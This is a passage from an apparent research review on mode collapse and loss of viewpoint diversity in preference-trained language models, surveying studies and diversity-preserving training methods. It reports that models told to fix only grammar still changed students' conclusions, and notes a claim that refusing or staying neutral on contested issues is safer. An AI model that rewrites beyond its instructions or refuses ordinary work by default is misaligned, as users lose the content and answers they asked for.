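1. Which action does the model choose when the prompt mentions no values?
2. Does it choose the right action when told to follow one side's values, and again when told to follow the other's?
3. Can it identify which action belongs to each side?

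Under supervised fine-tuning, the models came to take the trained side by default on nearly all test questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. They also did so on the new topics and when answering in their own words, although they had trained only on multiple-choice questions.

The models became less able to follow the other side as training continued, and weakening the KL penalty made this decline worse in both DPO and reinforcement learning. Their ability to identify the other side's action fell at a similar rate. Most failures therefore looked like an inability to recognize what the other side would do, and only a small share looked like a refusal to do it.

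That interpretation may be too strong. A question counted as recognized only if the model matched both sides correctly, so a model that always picks the individualist action, whatever the prompt asks, would score zero. Training may have taught the model a habit of choosing one action without destroying its understanding of the other. Two results favor this reading. The loss was easy to repair, and some models that no longer chose the opposing action could still argue for it in their own words, although that ability also declined with further training.

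Dierking and colleagues tried to repair the fully trained Llama models, which had almost no ability left to recognize or follow both sides, by briefly training them on correctly answered recognition questions. Both abilities rose above 90 percent on test questions, while the models largely kept their trained default. The researchers point out that similar wording in the training and test prompts may have helped. But a few updates could hardly have taught the models six dimensions of cultural values from scratch, so most of the knowledge must have survived. The paper also proposes stance-distribution matching, a way to control the default itself.

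Both kinds of loss occurred with supervised fine-tuning as well as with DPO. The experiment can't show whether DPO's penalty makes the losses worse, because the researchers had no common scale for the strength of the three methods. The questions also supplied both actions, so training did not penalize anything the models had written themselves.

Even so, some of these runs come close to penalizing a model's typical opinion. Before training, a model often leaned toward one side of a dimension, and the researchers trained one copy toward the opposite side. The DPO runs did this by lowering the probability of the action the model usually preferred and raising that of the other. The formerly less common position became dominant, and the model gradually lost the ability to take the one it had started with. These runs show that a preference penalty can reverse a model's bias without widening its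 range, though with only two actions per question, they can't show whether a third position would have gained.

### Comparing the training and the tests

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in how strongly training discouraged the missing answer and how much help the model got during testing.

| Study | What training favored | How the researchers looked for other answers | What they found |
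|---|---|---|---|
| Lake and colleagues | A helpful assistant | Ordinary questions | More answers presented both sides |
| Hou and Tang | A helpful assistant that reasons well | Facts that leave one solution | The models usually found rare solutions |
| Jang and colleagues | A helpful assistant | A request to estimate the public's answers | Estimates beat simulated people |
| Dierking and colleagues | One side of a value | An instruction to take the other side | The ability declined, then returned after brief retraining |

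The results agree that a model's usual answers understate what it can produce. In Dierking and colleagues' experiment, the models' default changed early, before they lost the ability to follow the other side. Ordinary assistants in the puzzle and survey studies look much like models at that early point. Dierking and colleagues trained against one particular position in every example, which none of the puzzle or survey studies did, and found losses that grew with the amount of training.

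The studies also agree fairly well about the effects of the training stages. Hou and Tang found that the Olmo 3 Think model already favored one solution after supervised fine-tuning, and saw no clear further change from DPO when they kept the system prompt the same. That fits the 4 percent loss that Karouzos and colleagues measured for DPO in the same series. The larger DPO effects in the Instruct model and in OLMo 2 suggest that DPO has more effect when earlier training has left more variety to remove.

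The tests still don't measure the same ability. In one, the model is given facts that rule out every other solution, which removes any conflict with its preference. In the other, the model is instructed to follow collectivist values but could still choose the individualist action, so it has to override what it learned. To compare the two abilities properly, researchers would have to run both kinds of test on the same versions of a model.

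It's also unclear how closely ordinary preference training resembles the one-sided kind. A general dataset covers thousands of subjects, and its preferred answers don't all take the same side. But they might on a particular subject, for instance if a reward model trained on pooled judgments gives every defense of current access a low score. Training on that subject would then be as one-sided as in the experiment, though probably with far fewer examples.

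## How alike models have become, and the effect on culture

If different models favored different sides of a question, their users could still come across several opinions. Pluralism is in more danger if all models favor the same answers and people repeat those answers in their own writing. Researchers have studied the first step by comparing finished models with one another, and the second by comparing people who wrote with and without an assistant. None of these studies isolated the effect of penalizing a model's own answers.

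### How similar different models' answers are

The best-known evidence that models are converging comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,070 open-ended queries that people had sent to GPT-4, such as requests for a motto or a product description. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and sampled 50 answers per query from each model. They converted the answers into vectors and measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little in common.

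When one model answered the same query repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Random pairs of answers to different queries scored 0.1 to 0.2. Answers from different models to the same query were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Qwen produced the same motto word for word. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the answers seemed to form two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

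Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated queries are the wrong comparison. Any two answers to the same query share a topic, a language and usually a format, so they will score much higher than 0.1 even if their ideas differ. They sorted the original answers from 43 of the models by idea, once with a language model that read the text and once by grouping the vectors. They then paired answers to the same query that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The table compares these pairs with the figures Jiang and colleagues reported for a sampling method meant to add variety.

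| Pairs of answers to the same query | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, from Jiang and colleagues | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, sorted by a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, sorted by vector | 61% | 32% |

A score above 0.8 is therefore poor evidence that two answers express the same idea. But the original pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some of the convergence remains under the stricter test. It isn't clear how much of that convergence is specific to models, because neither team has comparable answers from people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but gave up because they suspected language models had written most of them.

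The finding that a single image dominates also holds up. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of 750 new metaphors about time from 15 more recent models, and in 90.2 percent of the original answers. Only a small minority in either set used a weaver, so there was only one dominant image. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, and people have compared it to a river since Heraclitus. Parikh compared one-word answers by exact match, without using vectors, and found that models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories.

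The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* is worded more cautiously than the passages Schaeffer and colleagues quote. It describes the two clusters as regions that stand out visually in a two-dimensional plot, and the unrelated answers as only a guide to the scale.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the rarer metaphors matter for choosing a remedy, because alternatives that already appear can become more common without retraining. However, many of those metaphors came from answers that listed several. Of the 37 images in the new set, 26 appeared only in those answers, and the river's share of single-metaphor answers was 85 percent. Asking for a creative or unexpected metaphor lowered the most common idea's share from 48 percent to about 35 percent under the best wordings, among answers that could be sorted by idea, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase.

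### How judges score equally good answers

Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compare each of 500 pairs. They checked these judgments against scores from six reward models, scores from four language models acting as judges, and the probabilities that 56 language models gave to the answers. All three measures matched people's judgments less closely when the answers were of similar quality, and when people disagreed about them.

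This matters for training because even a small gap between the scores of two equally good answers could nearly eliminate one of them, as the earlier calculation showed.

Part of the lower agreement is unavoidable, though, because when people rate a group of answers about equally, most of the remaining differences in their ratings are noise, which no judge can predict. The correlations also don't show whether the judges favor common answers over rare ones. If the judges' errors were random, training would still concentrate on fewer answers, but not consistently on the most typical ones.

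### Agents assigned different cultures

One possible remedy for a narrow model is to run several copies of it, each with a different identity. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on values rather than wording in *Beyond Alignment*. They told five copies of a model to answer as people from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. Each copy, or agent, then answered 223 World Values Survey questions, whose options are ordered along a scale.

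They measured the distance between two sets of answers, x and y, as

√( Σ (x_k − y_k)² ) / √( Σ Δ_k² ),

where k is the question and Δ_k is the largest possible difference on its scale. An agent's alignment is 1 minus its distance from the most common answers in its assigned country. The system's diversity is the average distance between pairs of agents. The researchers report both on a scale from 0 to 100.

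A system can score fairly well on alignment and badly on diversity. Suppose most people in one country answer 1 on a four-point question and most in another answer 4, but the agents representing them answer 2 and 3. Each agent is only one step from its country, which gives an alignment of 67, but diversity falls from 100 to 33. Across 18 models, the correlation between alignment and diversity was only −0.12. With so few models, the true value could be anywhere from −0.56 to 0.37.

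People's answers in the five countries had a diversity of 44.07. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest with 36.12, while one version of Qwen scored 20.44. Newer models were not consistently better. Using different models for different countries raised both alignment and diversity, but the best of nearly 1.9 million combinations was still less diverse than people's answers.

Choosing other countries didn't close the gap either. Xu and colleagues tested every possible group of five from 19 countries on three models, and most groups scored between 20 and 30. The gap with people widened as they increased the number of agents from 2 to 19, probably because each new agent draws on the same model and gives answers within much the same range as the others'. Adding a country to the human comparison brings in answers from a new population.

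Letting the agents see one another's answers reduced diversity in all the systems tested, by an average of 1.27 points after one round, and further rounds did not restore it. The agents' alignment with their own countries rose slightly in most cases, so a developer who checked only alignment would usually have seen an improvement.

The comparison with people is imperfect because it sets one sampled answer from a model against the most common answer in a whole population. Some of the models' diversity also comes from random variation between samples, so the scores probably overstate how much the models really differ. A more serious problem for minority opinions is that the human figure represents each country by its most common answer, so a system could match it exactly without expressing any view held by a minority within those countries.

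### What writing assistants do to style

Whether similar models make people more alike depends on how people use them. The largest study, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*), has three parts and covers more than 880,000 texts.

The first part tracked stories on Reddit, local news articles and computer-science abstracts from 2018 onward. The researchers scored the complexity of each text's writing and calculated how much the scores varied each month. In all three collections, this variation declined after ChatGPT's release.

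ChatGPT did not necessarily cause the decline. Variation among the abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT's release. Variation among news articles dropped immediately after the release, which seems too soon for reporters to have changed how they worked, and the share of AI-written articles did not predict later changes in variation. More AI use did predict less variation among the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but the Reddit analysis had little data because it looked back 20 months in a series of only 83 months.

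A controlled experiment by Sourati and colleagues gives better evidence. They had three models polish 1,000 Reddit texts and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. They report that rewriting reduced the variation in complexity by 21 to 50 percent where the change was statistically significant, but variation rose by 23 percent when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts.

In the second part, they trained programs to guess an author's traits from the original writing, then tested the programs on rewritten versions. Accuracy fell for every trait. For political affiliation, the F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, fell from 0.66 to 0.59, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. The programs' mistakes were also lopsided, with Republicans taken for Democrats more often than before. The programs were trained only on unedited texts, so the unfamiliar style of the rewrites may explain part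 of the drop.

The third part tested whether particular kinds of words were the cause. Some links between words and traits disappeared after rewriting, but only in the loose sense that they were no longer statistically significant. The link between extraversion and pronouns, for example, lost significance although the correlation only fell from 0.064 to 0.055.

These habits may spread beyond model-edited text. According to Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026), researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development reviewed 740,249 hours of recorded content and found that words ChatGPT uses especially often, such as "meticulous", were becoming more common in everyday conversation. Neither result shows a loss of viewpoints, because people who share a vocabulary can still disagree.

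### From style to opinions

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, measured content as well as style. They asked 60 people from India and 58 from the United States to write in English about a favorite food, celebrity and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. Some participants, chosen at random, received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, which they could accept with one key.

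The suggestions made the Indian participants write more like the Americans. They chose more Western subjects, and when they wrote about Indian food and festivals, they described these more as an outsider would. Both groups became more productive, but the Americans gained more. Accepting a suggestion doesn't necessarily mean that a writer's preferences have changed. In an illustration in the paper, a writer who means to name the Indian actor Shah Rukh Khan is offered "Sylvester Stallone" and decides to leave it. The text still has one fewer mention of Khan for anyone who later reads it or trains a model on it.

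In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. About half of the 55 used it very little or only for information. Essays that took a neutral position were nearly 70 percent more common among the others, who had the model write much of the text. These heavy users also more often said that their essay was less creative and did not sound like them.

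Because participants chose how much to use the model, those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more. If the model did cause the shift, the result complicates the case for the two-sided answers that Lake and colleagues found in chat models. A two-sided answer includes a wider range of views, but if thousands of people submit such answers as their own essays, fewer essays defend either side, and the range of views across the population can narrow.

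Abdulhai and colleagues avoided the problem of self-selection in a second experiment. They took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, along with an expert's comments and the students' own revisions, and had three models revise the first drafts using the same comments. The models made larger changes than the students, whose small revisions had moved their essays in different directions, and moved the essays in the same direction, toward a region of the vector plot where no student's essay lay. This happened even when the models were told to correct only grammar. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku removed "perhaps" and added that the country was not ready until it could use the cars efficiently and enjoy their benefits.

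Sourati and colleagues, in contrast, concluded that rewriting preserves meaning, because 87 percent of rewritten texts had a similarity above 0.95 to the originals. The two findings may be compatible, because changing a few words can reverse a text's conclusion while leaving its topic, its examples and most of its vector unchanged. Schaeffer and colleagues' warning about similarity scores applies to both this result and the plot of student essays. The changed conclusions in the essays are stronger evidence than either the scores or the plot.

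The same team compared AI-written and human peer reviews at a major machine-learning conference, where an earlier analysis had attributed 21 percent of reviews to AI. The AI-written reviews gave scores one point higher on average and put less weight on the research's clarity and significance. Reviewers who use a model to write their reviews may already have had different standards, but a shared tool could change how a community judges work as well as how it writes.

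### Whether the effect feeds on itself

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that models narrow the range of language, perspectives and reasoning. Models learn the most common patterns in their training data, which overrepresent wealthy English-speaking societies. People then adopt these patterns, and their writing becomes training data for later models. They also suggest that the popularity of prompting models to work step by step may discourage more intuitive or associative ways of thinking, though this is mostly conjecture. Grimmett, in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, calls the published version of their review an opinion paper.

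The review attributes much of the problem to next-token prediction, which it says favors likely continuations over unusual ones. This explanation is incomplete, because a model that learned its training data perfectly and sampled without adjustment would reproduce minority views as often as they appear in the data. Parikh's results suggest that later training also contributes, since the largest shift toward the shared answers came during supervised fine-tuning.

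Post-training also depends on whose standards define a bad answer. USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* reports on an opinion piece by Yalda Daryani and colleagues, who say that companies hire reviewers in many countries but train them to apply Western criteria. They recommend judging answers by several standards instead.

How far the loop could shrink a minority view depends on whether people change their opinions or only their texts. Suppose 20 percent of residents want to keep current access to their streets, and a model writes 30 percent of all letters about it. Each new model learns from the latest letters but expresses this view half as often as it appears in them. If the other 70 percent of letters keep reflecting residents' real opinions, the view's share of all letters settles at 16.5 percent. But if those writers also come to repeat the mix of views they read,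 the share shrinks by 15 percent each round and is below 4 percent after ten rounds.

An experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, provides some evidence that writing with an opinionated model shifts users' own views toward the model's. The second outcome would require such shifts to last and to occur in people who only read the text. The studies of student essays and writing style did not follow anyone long enough to test this.

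### Individual gains and different tools

People have good reasons to use these assistants. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge in their review that they can make communication more efficient and more positive in tone, especially in formal settings. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, which *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarizes, access to a model's ideas improved individual stories but made them more alike. When Anderson and colleagues studied people generating ideas, each person felt more productive, but the group's ideas became more similar. A writer who judges the tool by the quality of a single story can't see this loss of variety.

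An experiment by Padmakumar and He comes closer to identifying the stage of training responsible. As *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes it, people wrote argumentative essays with a base model, with a version of InstructGPT trained on human feedback, or with no AI. Essays written with the feedback-trained model were less diverse, which Parikh attributes to that training. Even this comparison can't isolate the effect of penalizing typical answers, because training on feedback also makes preferred answers more likely. Researchers would have to give writers two copies of one model that differ only in whether training penalized its typical answers.

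Using several assistants might reduce some of the convergence. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that one general assistant may pull many writers toward the same ideas, while assistants with different roles may expose them to more ideas but risk distracting them. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that the gain will be limited if the assistants all run on similar models.

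Assistants could also be adapted to each user. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) presents a formal model in which a shared assistant helps each user but reduces the population's diversity, and personalization can preserve that diversity under some conditions. An assistant that learned a Nigerian writer's English, or a resident's opposition to car-free streets, would stop pulling that person toward the average. But it would also be less likely to show that person how others write or think, so users could stay different from one another while seeing less of those differences.

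## Training methods meant to preserve the range of answers

Developers who want to preserve the range of a model's answers have to decide which distribution to aim for. In the car-free streets example, suppose the base model defends current access in 1 percent of its answers, while 20 percent of residents hold that view. Training that preserves the base model's distribution leaves the figure at 1 percent, so the model still doesn't represent the residents. A developer could also choose another mix, such as equal shares for all three positions. Researchers have designed methods for each of these aims. Nearly all of them change the training target, and several still penalize some of the model's own answers.

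### Removing only the invalid answers

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, keep the base model's distribution and take out only the invalid answers. Their target is

p(y) proportional to base(y)·valid(y),

where valid(y) is 1 if a checker accepts answer y and 0 if it doesn't. If C is the only invalid answer in the five-answer example, A's probability becomes 0.667, B's 0.278, D's 0.044 and E's 0.011. B is still 25 times as likely as E.

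No other distribution that avoids invalid answers is as close to the base model. To see why, let Z be the total probability that the base model gives to valid answers, which is 0.9 here. For any distribution q that contains only valid answers,

KL(q ‖ base) = KL(q ‖ p) − log Z.

The last term is the same for every q, and KL(q ‖ p) is zero only when q equals p, so the smallest possible distance is −log 0.9, or 0.105. A model that always answered A would also avoid every invalid answer, but its distance would be 0.511.

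Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty approaches the same target if valid answers earn 1, invalid ones earn 0, and β shrinks toward zero. Kruszewski and colleagues therefore attribute the loss of variety to the measure of distance that training minimizes, not to the target. The measure matters because a real model can't match the target exactly. The table compares two imperfect models.

| Model | Reverse KL, KL(model ‖ target) | Forward KL, KL(target ‖ model) |
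|---|---|---|
| Gives only A and B, in the target's proportions | 0.06 | infinite |
| Unchanged base model, which still gives C | infinite | 0.11 |

Reverse KL averages over the model's own answers, so giving C is ruinous while never giving D or E costs little. Forward KL averages over the target's answers, so the costs are the other way round. Ordinary reinforcement learning minimizes reverse KL. Kruszewski and colleagues use a family of measures that runs from forward KL, at α = 0, to reverse KL, at α = 1. Each answer the model samples earns

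min( ( p(y) / π(y) )^(1−α) − 1, 10 ),

where π(y) is the model's current probability for the answer. An invalid answer earns −1. A valid one earns more than zero only if the model gives it less often than the target does.

Suppose α is 0.25 and the model has stopped giving C, but now gives A 90 percent of the time and B 8 percent. A earns −0.20 and B earns 1.5, so training makes A less likely. This penalizes one of the model's own typical answers even though it is valid, but the penalty disappears once A is back at its target share. With α = 0.999, A and B would both earn almost zero, so training would hardly distinguish between them.

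The researchers tested the method on proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. They took a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover and about 10,000 problems, set aside 200 of the problems for testing, and gave each trained model 256 attempts at each test problem. GRPO without a KL penalty did much better than the original model on the first attempt, but the original overtook it by 16 attempts. The model trained with α = 0.25 solved more problems within 256 attempts than any other model in the comparison, and also beat the original on first attempts. The model trained with α = 0.999 did about as well as GRPO on first attempts.

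Training with GRPO or with α = 0.999 made many medium-difficulty problems easy, but the model could no longer solve a number of hard ones. With α = 0.25, only three problems became unsolvable. On one problem, the GRPO-trained model wrote the same proof sixteen times. Adding a strong KL penalty to GRPO, a simpler remedy, also kept most of the hard problems solvable. These results come from one model and one kind of task, as Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge.

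*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers trying to prevent the loss of variety have neglected alternatives to reverse KL. Li and colleagues approximate forward KL within each group of answers that GRPO samples. They pull the model toward a target in which an answer's share of the group depends only on its reward. On combinatorial problems, such as finding short routes, solution quality rose from 40.1 to 43.9 percent of a near-optimal reference. The gain in mathematics was about 2 percent. The method can't promote an answer that never appears in a group.

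*SAGE* (2026), however, warns that loosening the tie to the reference model, including by replacing reverse KL with forward KL, often makes training unstable and can reduce accuracy on the first attempt. GX-Chen and colleagues add that putting a forward-KL penalty on top of a reward differs from minimizing forward KL to a chosen target, because the penalty changes the target. The new target may be just as concentrated.

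None of this work involved opinions. If the filter were applied to them, it would remove any that a reward model or a panel of people rejected. The base model's proportions are also a questionable standard, because they come from text that covers some groups far better than others. Dierking and colleagues collected survey questions on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans took opposite sides. Their model gave the liberal group's answer to 82 percent of the political questions even before they trained it. A filter that accepted both sides as valid would keep that lean.

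### Equal shares for good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues see the base model's proportions as part of the problem, since a target that preserves them keeps rare answers rare. Their remedy is called mode anchored reward augmentation, or MARA. Under a KL penalty, the target makes two answers equally likely when

r(y) + β·log p_ref(y)

is the same for both. MARA therefore chooses an anchor z, which is a good answer that the reference model finds likely. It then gives every answer y above a quality threshold the reward

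r(z) + β·( log p_ref(z) − log p_ref(y) ).

Answers below the threshold keep their original reward. The table applies the rule to the example with C invalid. The other four answers have an original reward of 1, β is 0.02, and A is the anchor.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward under MARA | Share if training only removes C | Share under MARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.25 |
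| B | 0.25 | 1.018 | 0.278 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.04 | 1.054 | 0.044 | 0.25 |
| E | 0.01 | 1.082 | 0.011 | 0.25 |

Diverse Preference Optimization also aims for roughly equal shares, but by choosing which pairs of answers to train on, while MARA changes only the reward and doesn't need to measure how different two answers are. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a related correction that divides rewards by the outcome's probability, so rare successes count for more.

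GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on language models, using tasks with and without checkable answers, and on a model that designs molecules. They report that it increased variety without reducing quality. They did not count viewpoints, and two features of the method could cause problems in a test that did.

MARA makes each good answer equally likely, so a position that people can phrase in more ways gets a larger share of the probability. If 40 good answers recommend expansion with exemptions and two defend current access, the defense of current access gets about 5 percent. MARA also gives the largest bonus to the answers that are least likely under the reference model. This is the right correction for a neglected opinion, but if the reward model mistakenly rates an incoherent answer as good, MARA will promote it more than an ordinary one.

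### Matching what people prefer

If the aim is to represent a population, neither the base model's proportions nor equal shares will do. Since pure reward maximization would leave out even a 49 percent minority, *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* proposes preference matching, which replaces the KL penalty with an entropy term, so that training maximizes the average of

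r(y) − log π(y).

The exact solution makes each answer's probability proportional to exp( r(y) ). An 80–20 preference between two answers corresponds to a reward gap of log 4, so the trained model would give them 80 and 20 percent of the time, regardless of how often the reference model gave each one. Under the usual KL penalty with β = 1, if the reference model gave the majority's answer 95 percent of the time, the trained model would give it 98.7 percent of the time.

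Without the reference model, nothing else keeps the model's text sensible. Each nonsense string earns a low reward, but there are so many that their combined weight can exceed that of a sensible answer. If each earned 20 less than a sensible answer, its weight would be about two billionths as large, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion strings of just two tokens. The practical version of the method is therefore limited to responses that resemble natural language.

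Preference matching reduced the KL divergence between the trained model and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, but much of the mismatch remained. The tests compared the trained model with the reward model, not with people, so they can't show whether the reward model gets a group's preferences wrong. Like MARA, the method works on individual texts, so if the majority's position had five equally good phrasings and the minority's had one, an 80–20 preference would become a 95–5 split in the model's answers.

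### Several reward models instead of one

A single reward model also has to put everyone's preferences on one scale. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) instead train a small set of weighted reward models. They call the set pairwise calibrated if, for any two answers, the weighted share of reward models that score the first higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. If 20 percent of people prefer the defense of current access over a case for expansion, reward models with 20 percent of the weight should score the defense higher.

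A developer could then train a separate language model with each reward model. The three kinds of pluralism correspond to three ways of using these language models: presenting all their answers, choosing the model that suits the user, or picking a model at random according to the weights.

The method needs several votes on each pair of answers, but not the voters' identities. The first reward model is trained to predict the vote shares. Each later one is trained to correct the set's remaining errors, and the researchers then recompute the weights. They prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable unless P equals NP, but that small sets with low error exist. The number of reward models needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

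On four preference datasets, sets of two to four reward models built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model matched the votes better than any single reward model that always picks a side could. This is a fairly low bar, because always picking the majority's answer on an 80–20 pair gives a squared error of 0.04, while an ordinary reward model's graded score can express the split exactly. The more useful property of a set is that at least one of its reward models can rank the minority's answer first. The researchers had the reward models rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts, mostly about values and controversial topics, and the rankings differed. They did not train language models with these rewards or count the positions in the answers.

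The approach can misrepresent minorities because votes on pairs don't show which preferences go together. If 20 percent of annotators prefer replies in dialect and 20 percent defend current access, the votes don't reveal whether these are the same people. A reward model in the set may therefore combine preferences that no one person holds.

Removing extreme views could do more harm. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove reward models that disagree with the annotators unusually often without losing much calibration. Suppose a fifth of the annotators disagree with everyone else on every pair. The majority's reward model disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator 20 percent of the time, and the minority's does so 80 percent of the time. A cutoff of three times the lowest achievable disagreement rate would remove the minority's reward model, while a cutoff of four times that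 rate would keep it.

Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than calibration on highly contested or sensitive issues. They add that an apparently neutral answer can still be biased in its framing.

### Training on distributions

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) trains a model without a reward, using more than 90 tasks that have no single right output. The tasks include survey answers, people's preferences between chatbots, poems in a given format and draws from random distributions. Each training example contains a description of the task, followed by several outputs from the same source, such as one person's answers to a series of questions. The model learns to predict only the outputs.

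The model predicts the first output from the description alone, so it does best by matching its probabilities to the distribution of real outputs. It can also use earlier outputs to predict later ones, so it learns to adapt to a particular person or source. The training is a form of supervised fine-tuning with no explicit penalty, like the survey training by Skobelev and colleagues, but it covers many kinds of distribution, and the researchers tested it on datasets not used in training.

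Two of those datasets cover people's opinions. GlobalOQA contains questions from international surveys, and Habermas records people's agreement with statements on a seven-point scale. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each model's answers and people's answers, where zero is a perfect match.

| Model and dataset | Base model | Assistant version | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
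| Gemma 3 12B, GlobalOQA | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B, GlobalOQA | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GlobalOQA | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Habermas | 0.147 | 0.436 | 0.149 |
| Qwen3 14B, Habermas | 0.127 | 0.434 | 0.123 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Habermas | 0.155 | 0.242 | 0.151 |

The assistant versions matched people's opinions much less closely than their base models did, and Spectrum Tuning mostly only equaled the base models. Its clearer advantage is reliability: after Spectrum Tuning, models put above 90 percent of their probability on the permitted answers, compared with only about half for the base models. The figures in the table leave out the probability on other answers.

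The tuned models also produced valid and varied outputs on 22 tasks whose outputs a program could check. Given only a description of the task and 100 attempts, the tuned Gemma produced an average of 40.5 different valid outputs, compared with 6.2 for the better of the other two versions. The figures were 32.2 and 10.1 for Qwen, and 37.4 and 24.0 for Llama.

The method helped less with predicting individuals' answers. Given some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey, the tuned Gemma predicted the next one correctly 42.6 percent of the time, compared with 42.1 percent for the base model and 40.4 percent for the assistant. The models differed much more in calibration. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 22 percentage points for the assistant and less than 1 for the tuned model.

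Sorensen and colleagues found that training on varied outputs gave a lower average divergence from the target distributions (0.086) than training on questions that test knowledge and ability (0.111), with the same format and number of examples. This fits the view that the training target matters most.

Models trained with Spectrum Tuning aren't ready to use as assistants. They performed about as well as base models on general tests, worse than the assistant versions, and often ignored instructions such as "In five words". Sorensen and colleagues say that chatting well and covering the range of answers may conflict so much that developers will need a separate model for each.

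A model that matches a population will also repeat the population's mistakes. If 30 percent of people believe a medical myth, the myth will appear in 30 percent of the answers from a model that matches them perfectly. That is what a researcher simulating a survey wants, but it is dangerous for someone asking about a symptom. Matching therefore suits questions of taste and value better than questions of fact, and someone has to decide which kind each question is.

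### Setting the mix of viewpoints directly

Dierking and colleagues leave that decision to the developer. After showing that one-sided training can weaken a model's ability to take the other side, they propose a way to keep several viewpoints in its default answers. For each question that calls for pluralism, the developer specifies a target q, which gives the share of answers that should express each viewpoint. Training then maximizes the usual reward with its KL penalty, subject to the constraint

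KL( p_model ‖ q ) ≤ ε,

where p_model is the distribution of viewpoints in the model's answers and ε is the permitted mismatch.

This method counts viewpoints and not texts, so a position gains nothing from having many phrasings. Dierking and colleagues prove that the constraint changes only how often each viewpoint appears. Within a viewpoint, the best-scoring answers remain as dominant as ordinary training would make them. They also derive the resulting shares. If ordinary training would give viewpoint s the share p(s), the constrained share is proportional to

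p(s)^(1−a)·q(s)^a,

where a lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the constraint tightens. The table applies this to a model that ordinary training would leave recommending exemptions 90 percent of the time, with the residents' views as the target.

| Position | Ordinary training | a = 0.5 | a = 0.9 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand with exemptions | 90% | 67% | 37% | 30% |
| Expand broadly | 9% | 27% | 47% | 50% |
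| Keep current access | 1% | 6% | 16% | 20% |

Even a fairly strong constraint leaves current access well short of its target, because the formula multiplies the two shares instead of averaging them. But as long as the separate penalty for missing the target stays at a fixed strength, every viewpoint in the target keeps some probability, even if the developer weakens the ordinary KL penalty. That probability may be small if the viewpoint's best answers earn much lower rewards.

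The practical version, called stance-distribution matching, uses two AI judges. One identifies prompts that involve the disagreement in question, and the other rates where each of the model's answers falls between the two opposing views. A reliable estimate for a single prompt would take many samples, so the method pools the ratings from all relevant prompts and compares their distribution with the target.

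Pooling the questions weakens the guarantee, because a model could reach a 50–50 target by always taking the individualist side on questions about money and the collectivist side on questions about family. Someone who asked a single question repeatedly would then never see both sides. Dierking and colleagues say a target for the whole set of questions is arguably more natural, because people don't usually ask a model the same thing repeatedly.

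The researchers have tried the method in two settings so far, both involving everyday decisions that reflect cultural values. In each, they rewarded an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for taking one side of one value dimension and set a target mix of answers for another. The model's answers concentrated on the rewarded side of the first dimension and moved closer to the target mix on the second. This is one of the few training results in which researchers set a mix of viewpoints and then measured it. They haven't yet shown that the model can still take either side when asked.

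The result also depends on the judge that labels the answers. Suppose it correctly labels only half of the answers that defend current access and labels the other half as support for expansion. To reach a measured share of 20 percent, the model would have to defend current access in 40 percent of its answers. If the judge mostly mislabels answers in dialect, the model could also raise the measured share by expressing the minority view in Standard English. Training could then meet its target for opinions while removing dialect from the answers. Nobody has tested this, but the evidence that language models judge dialects differently makes it a reasonable concern.

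### Covering several viewpoints in one answer

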